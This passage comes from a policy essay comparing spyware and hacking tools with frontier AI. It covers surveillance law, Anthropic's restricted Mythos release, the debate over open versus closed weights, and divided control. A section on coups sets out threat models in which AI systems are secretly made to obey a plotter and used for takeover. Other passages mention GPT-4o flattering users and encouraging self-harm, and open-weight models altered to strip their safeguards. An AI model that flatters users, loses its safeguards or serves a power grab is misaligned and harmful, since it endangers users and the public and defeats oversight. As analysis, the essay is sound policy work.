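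States can also decide whom a holder is allowed to serve. In June 2026 the United States imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted them. An export control can keep a model from a foreign secret police force, which a company might not manage by itself, but it can also keep the model from a foreign hospital that wants to find vulnerabilities in its own network. Officials can also use their power to impose and lift such controls as leverage when they want a favour from the company.

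### What "lawful use" fails to exclude

A promise to use a tool lawfully excludes only some abuse. An officer who spies on a former girlfriend breaks the law in most countries, and the Polish officers charged with hacking a lawyer without a court's consent broke the law too, if the prosecutors' allegations are true. But the authorities responsible for much of the surveillance described earlier say it was lawful. The Greek government calls its wiretap of Thanasis Koukakis lawful, Law and Justice says courts approved its use of Pegasus, and Copasir approved the surveillance of the three Italian activists.

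Laws written when surveillance took a lot of labour can also permit things that the legislators who passed them would not have wanted. Suppose the law lets an agency buy location records from data brokers without a warrant. While analysts must go through the records by hand, the agency will follow only a few hundred suspects. Once AI can do that work, the agency can follow everyone under the same law. This is the most convincing part of Amodei's case, because the law has in effect become more permissive without anyone voting to change it.

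Secrecy makes the promise even harder to enforce. If a programme is classified, the people who judge whether it is lawful usually work for the government that runs it. Citizens who do not know about the programme cannot challenge it in court, and neither can the company, because it cannot see the prompts.

Anthropic's own limits would not exclude most targeted repression. They prohibit *mass* surveillance of *Americans*. An agency that used Claude to search one American reporter's phone would not be conducting mass surveillance, and the terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, which could include a foreign dissident's messages. The limits would not have covered the case of Krzysztof Brejza, who was one man and not an American. They address the new danger that AI could be used to watch everybody, but not the older danger of targeted surveillance, for which spyware is notorious.

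### Checks that need outsiders

A holder can, on its own, refuse to sell to governments with a record of abuse, publish its terms of sale, and withhold the next model or update from a customer it no longer trusts. These steps are worth taking, and Paragon's treatment of Italy shows that even a spyware company will sometimes take one.

A judge has to decide whether a particular target is legitimate, because neither Paragon nor Anthropic knows, or should know, why an agency is interested in someone. After approving a warrant, the judge also needs to know whether the operator kept to it, which requires an inspector with security clearance, access to the logs and a job that does not depend on the agency. For AI, the inspector would also need the prompts, or at least a random sample. The inspector could usefully start with the risk scores that the government version of Claude already records,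 which at present can be read only by the organisation that might be committing the abuse.

Legislatures have to decide what surveillance of citizens is allowed, so that the limits do not depend on which company won the contract. They can also protect companies that refuse contract terms. By July 2026, the next year's defence spending bill included a provision that would stop the Pentagon from labelling a domestic company a supply-chain risk for such a refusal, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War* (2026), a spectator's account of a hearing in the California case. This would make refusal less risky for every supplier, including those that have not yet dared to refuse.

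Official bodies can fail too, especially when the governing party appoints their members. Citizen Lab and Amnesty found much of the spyware abuse that vendors, judges and parliaments had missed, because spyware leaves traces on a victim's phone that an independent laboratory can examine. An AI model that sorts recordings inside a ministry leaves nothing on the phones of the people it flags, so no outside laboratory will find out if it is used against them. An inspector inside the ministry is therefore more necessary for AI than for spyware.

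## Does the comparison favour keeping frontier AI in few hands?

In early 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic, not an inspector or legislature, decided who should have it, and in April gave it to about 50 organisations. That put the model near the closed end of the scale, closer to EternalBlue than to Mimikatz. The history of hacking tools supports arguments for and against that decision, but it is a poor guide to some features of AI.

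### The release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff used the model to find thousands of zero-days in the several weeks before announcing it on 7 April, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

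Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models before long and feared that some would release them carelessly. It hoped that the maintainers of important software would use the head start to fix the flaws. It gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

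The restriction failed in a small way on its first day. Fortune (2026) reports that members of a private online chat group gained access to the model, partly because one of them was a contractor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that a source told Bloomberg the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes, and that Anthropic said it was investigating. A criminal with a similar contact might have done serious damage.

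The US government also began to influence who got the model. In mid-April the administration sought wider access for itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). It then opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reports that officials doubted Anthropic had enough computing capacity. Anthropic replied that compute "is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Officials who want a scarce tool for the state have a reason to keep other customers out, so their advice on who else should have it is not impartial.

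On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, after several weeks of work with the government and others. By then the first partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later the company released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos. If a question about hacking, biology or chemistry set off Fable's safeguards, an older and weaker model answered instead, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

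Export controls interrupted access to both versions that month, but the arrangement has lasted. The public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access. Anthropic kept the model's general abilities from the public for only nine weeks, but still limits who can use its most dangerous hacking and biological abilities.

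### The case for restriction

Nobody can take back a model after publishing its weights. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people download over 3 million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these two cases. It also reports that people have altered thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Much of that harm probably results from open release, because a hosted service can refuse such requests and close the account.

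Z.AI publishes the weights of its GLM models, but it also co-wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which recommends that developers set more cautious limits for an open release than for a hosted one because they cannot correct a mistake once the weights are public.

Irreversibility would matter less if defenders always gained more than attackers. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that everyone should have technology that favours defence, but that if a technology favours attack and could cause a catastrophe, governments should keep it from terrorists. Their main example is engineered viruses, because a virus copies itself while a cure takes a long time to develop. They also worry about power grids and water systems, whose operators often cannot stop the machinery to install a fix. A hacker who burned out transformers could cause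 damage that takes years to repair. They propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

A small probability of such a catastrophe could outweigh all the crime considered so far. On a generous count, open hacking tools account for about seven American hospital deaths a year. If publishing a virologist-level model added a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone would start a pandemic that kills ten million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, over 140 times the hospital figure.

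Nobody can measure a probability that small, and a pessimist could use the same calculation against almost any technology. The calculation needs evidence that the model supplies something attackers lack. Hendrycks and colleagues cite AI systems that beat experts on virology tests, and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 despite its limited expertise. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, answer that a biological attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill. Both sides can be right, because removing one obstacle raises the probability of an attack without making an attack easy. With so many lives at stake, that seems enough reason to withhold the weights of models that match expert virologists.

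It is not a reason to withhold every capable model. A developer may be able to publish one that never learned the dangerous biology. Casper and colleagues describe a way to filter training data that used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Another attempt at filtering, on gpt-oss, did not work. Filtering looks less promising for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

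A restriction also has to cover every developer that can build such a model. In a July 2026 speech, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for both encouraging open source and ensuring security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. An American ban on Chinese models would not be enough, because people everywhere else could still download them, as *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) points out. China and the United States would probably find it easier to agree about biological viruses, which threaten both countries, than about hacking, which both governments do.

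### The case for spreading the technology

Kapoor and Narayanan expect nonproliferation, meaning limits on who has a capability, to delay its spread by a few months at most. Governments can guard the enriched uranium needed for a nuclear weapon, but the basic methods of AI are public and open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. To enforce a limit for longer, a government would have to require licences for new models and restrict open weights, and perhaps even hosted access. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that it would then claim similar powers over each new technology, and they ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. Hendrycks and colleagues do draw one fairly clear line, between virologists and everyone else, but drawing one for hacking would be much harder.

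The alternative is resilience, which reduces harm whoever has the capability. For hacking, this could mean testing the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying people who report software flaws. For biology, it could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats open weights as a greater risk than Kapoor and Narayanan do, but it too holds that nobody can rely on prevention alone once weights are public.

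Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers as an encouraging precedent. These programs feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, and for years they have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, but they became mainly a defender's tool. One reason is that a software maker has better access to its own code than an attacker does. This is more reassuring for Apple than for a hospital, which cannot change the code it buys and has to install other people's fixes.

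The Stimson Center argues that restriction concentrates power in a few companies and American agencies while diverting money and attention from defence. It notes that the Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The proposed cut is a serious problem for resilience, but weak evidence that restriction caused the neglect of defence, since the government could pay for both restriction and defence.

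There is less disagreement about Mythos Preview than this suggests. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that one might help in the short run. Anthropic, for its part, thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations will eventually need such models. How much a delay is worth depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose they fix a constant fraction of the remaining flaws each month until attackers get an equally good model:

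| Remaining flaws fixed each month | Left after 3 months | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, perhaps a hospital | 94% | 89% | 78% |
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 30%, perhaps a browser maker | 34% | 12% | 1% |

The rates are invented, but they illustrate how a six-month delay can greatly help organisations that already fix flaws quickly and do little for a neglected hospital. If extra staff raised the hospital's rate from 2% to 10%, it would fix about four times as many flaws during the same delay. Restriction therefore helps much more when someone also pays for resilience. Anthropic calls checking, reporting and fixing flaws the bottleneck. But its first pledge offered 25 times as much in credits for its own model as in cash for open-source security, although the model can help write fixes.

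In a set of slides, Narayanan warns that nonproliferation makes shocks more sudden when they come. This concern is fair for the hospital in the table, which is almost as exposed after a year as it was at the start and may have stopped worrying. It applies much less to the browser maker.

### Closed weights, divided control

A company can keep a model's weights private and still give up sole control over who uses the model and how. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) recommends that developers share their most powerful capabilities with several independent parties, let outside auditors examine the training data, and keep reviewable records of what insiders ask the models to do. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one company. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose releasing models in tiers, with a model becoming more open as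 its developer shows that it is safe. They consider it a weakness of the present system that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

Anthropic's three tiers are a step in this direction, but Anthropic decides who qualifies. The company has suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to such work. That would be an improvement, at least if neither Anthropic nor the White House could dismiss the body's members.

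Supporters of restricting frontier AI can accept divided control. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a single government project to build superintelligence, because rival states would probably sabotage it rather than accept permanent inferiority. They also think it implausible that a company could protect its model weights from a superpower's spies, so they aim to keep dangerous models from terrorists and accept that several states will have them.

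### Could exclusive access lead to a coup?

Forethought points out that seizing power takes a lot of people. A general has to persuade soldiers to obey, and even a dictator depends on police and officials who might refuse. Forethought expects AI to surpass the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, persuasion and political strategy, and companies to be able to run millions of copies at once. A plotter who controlled those copies would need far fewer human supporters.

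Forethought also expects very few people to control such a workforce. Rising costs will force some companies out. If AI takes over AI research, the leading company may get further ahead of its rivals, and a government may merge the remaining projects for security reasons. The leading project's managers will have good reasons to restrict dangerous abilities, but a chief executive or a president could demand an exemption. As AI replaces researchers, fewer employees will know what the newest model can do. When Forethought published its argument in April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally.

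A small group with exclusive access could then try to hack the army's robots and drones, secretly build its own weapons, or plan a gradual and outwardly legal takeover of the courts and elections. It would not have to defeat the whole army. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could keep other units from intervening.

Anthropic briefly had exclusive access to Mythos Preview, and for several weeks before the announcement the company held thousands of zero-days. A dishonest insider could have used a few of them to read politicians' messages, though nothing suggests that anyone did. Most employees of a spyware company never have access to so many exploits.

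The lead was short, however. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, and AISI soon described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a similar jump. So far, rising costs have not left one company alone in the lead.

A seven-month lead would matter much more if progress accelerated. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, a company seven months ahead can automate hacking tasks about 2.8 times as long as the ones its rivals can automate. If AI doing AI research cut the doubling time to one month and the rivals stayed seven months behind, the leader's tasks would be 128 times as long. Forethought's argument therefore depends heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research, and on whether it speeds up the leader's research more than everyone else's.

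A coup also requires turning superior hacking into power over people. Until robots replace most soldiers, someone who takes over a defence ministry's computers needs people willing to arrest the opposition. Forethought says the scenarios require AI far beyond what existed in 2025. Models have since become much better at hacking, but no army has yet handed most of its fighting to machines, so a sudden coup of this kind looks unlikely for now.

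A gradual takeover by an elected leader requires much less. Forethought describes a head of state who uses AI to watch opponents, prosecute them selectively and replace officials who might object. The hacking of Krzysztof Brejza's phone and the use of his messages on state television were a small and incomplete version of this. Such a leader does not need exclusive access to AI, because the advantage comes from having police, prosecutors and phone records. Sharing AI more widely would therefore do little to stop this kind of takeover.

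Having more suppliers makes it easier for a government to find one that will help with surveillance, but it can also make a coup harder. A plotter who wants to overpower everyone else has to contend with every supplier that stays loyal to the law.

Suppose each supplier of military AI has an independent 5% chance of secretly making its systems obey a plotter. With one supplier, the plotter has a 5% chance of controlling all the forces. With four suppliers, each responsible for a quarter of the forces, a plotter who needs at least three of them has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. But if a quarter of the forces is enough, the plotter's chance is about 19%, almost four times the risk with one supplier. A few battalions have carried out coups before, which suggests that a quarter might sometimes be enough. Dividing the forces among suppliers therefore helps only if the loyal forces are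 able and willing to stop the disloyal ones.

Forethought recommends that legislators and auditors have powerful AI too, so that they can check the executive and large technology companies. Anthropic's gated release did not divide political power in this way. Its named partners are mostly large technology companies, and the National Security Agency, another user, belongs to the executive branch. Giving legislators and auditors access seems worthwhile even if the probability of a coup is very small, because a ruler who no longer needed human officials might stay in power indefinitely. Irreversibility is the best argument against open weights, and it also counts against leaving closed weights with a few people.

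### Where hacking tools are a poor guide

Pegasus does nothing but hack phones, so its vendor cannot offer the public a useful version without that ability. An AI company can let a billion people use a model without releasing the weights, and can block dangerous requests. Closing the weights therefore deprives the public of much less than a comparison with hacking tools suggests. This strengthens the case for closed weights with divided control more than any other position, because that arrangement allows wide use without an irreversible release.

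Monitoring also puts users' privacy at risk. By default, customers of Mythos models must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety checks, though the company is developing a system that would leave the data on the customer's own computers. If an AI company stores what hundreds of millions of people ask, a government can demand the records. Someone planning a protest under a repressive government is safer with a model that runs on her own laptop, which is a good reason to keep less dangerous models open.

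AI is also useful for far more than hacking, which strengthens the case for spreading it. Restricting Cobalt Strike inconveniences some security professionals, whereas restricting a general model can affect scientists, translators and small companies in every country. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run, but they admit that there is little direct evidence on open-weight AI. Hosted models can provide many of the same benefits, but they are less suitable for a hospital that cannot send records abroad or a country that fears losing access. The export controls of June 2026 showed that this fear is reasonable, and the Stimson Center expects it to lead some countries to choose Chinese models.

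Penetration testers use Mimikatz to show clients their weaknesses, but somebody still has to fix them. AI can find a flaw, write the fix and watch for intruders, so defenders lose more without it than they would without Mimikatz. This supports wide access in the long run, as Hugging Face's use of open-weight models in its own defence suggests, but with a head start for defenders, who need time to make repairs. According to Import AI (2026), AISI thinks defenders have only "a short window to prepare" before models with today's best hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards.

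The record of hacking tools is weak evidence about extreme risks. Ransomware has never killed thousands of people in a single attack, but a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about an 82% chance of not happening in twenty years. The risk of such a disaster could therefore still outweigh all the harm from ordinary crime. This favours restricting access to AI that could help people engineer viruses. It also favours dividing control of AI, because the absence of any AI-assisted coup so far is equally weak evidence that none will happen.

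The most important difference between hacking tools and AI models is how publishing them affects repression. If a spyware exploit were published, police would eventually lose it as well, because phone makers would fix the flaw. But police could keep using a published model that transcribes and sorts phone calls, and other police forces would gain access to it. The earlier judgement that closed tools probably do more attributable harm than open ones relied on the assumption that 30% of spyware abuse depends on the tools staying closed. For AI surveillance, that share is probably close to zero and could be negative.

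Fear of repression is therefore a weak reason to publish the weights of the most capable models. It is a better reason to let phone makers use those models to find flaws, as Anthropic did when it included Apple and Google among its first partners. Keeping frontier models closed would also do little to protect dissidents, because older open models can already do some of the sorting. Dissidents' safety depends more on what the law lets the state record and on whether anyone outside the police can check.
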